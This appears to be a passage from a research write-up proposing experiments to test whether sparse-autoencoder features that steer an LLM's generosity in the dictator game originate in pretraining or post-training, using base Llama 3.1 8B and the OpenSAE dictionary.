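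Steering leaves a further gap, because it can identify what controls a model's gifts now without revealing which stage of training created that control.

To identify what actually caused a model's leaning, researchers would have to show that the original data contained enough of the suspected material and that the leaning appeared when training reached that material. The strongest evidence would be a second model that was trained without the material and lacked the leaning.

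### Looking for the features in the base model

Zhang and colleagues tested only the tuned model. Repeating their experiment on its base version would show whether the features for giving existed before post-training. The feature dictionary they used, THU-KEG's *OpenSAE*, is already suitable because it was trained on "LLaMA-3.1-8B", which by its name is the base model. The experiment would still be needed, because a feature can appear in that dictionary without the base model using it to divide money.

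Researchers would write the dictator game as a passage about a generous, selfish or unspecified player and let the base model complete the amount. They would check whether the same features separate the generous and selfish passages, then swap and steer those features as before. If the features had no effect on the amount, post-training probably created their role in giving. If they did have an effect and the unspecified player already gave about half, the leaning probably predates post-training. If they had an effect but the unspecified player gave much less, that would suggest post-training strengthened a tendency the base model already had.

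Lu, Gallagher and colleagues took a direction for the assistant's general character from tuned models and found that it had understandable effects in the base models. A similar result for giving would separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training as a whole. It would not separate the effects of training on example answers from those of training on ratings, because Meta released only the base and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints between these stages, but it would need its own feature dictionary. THU-KEG estimates that training a dictionary of this size for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 days on a single high-end graphics processor.
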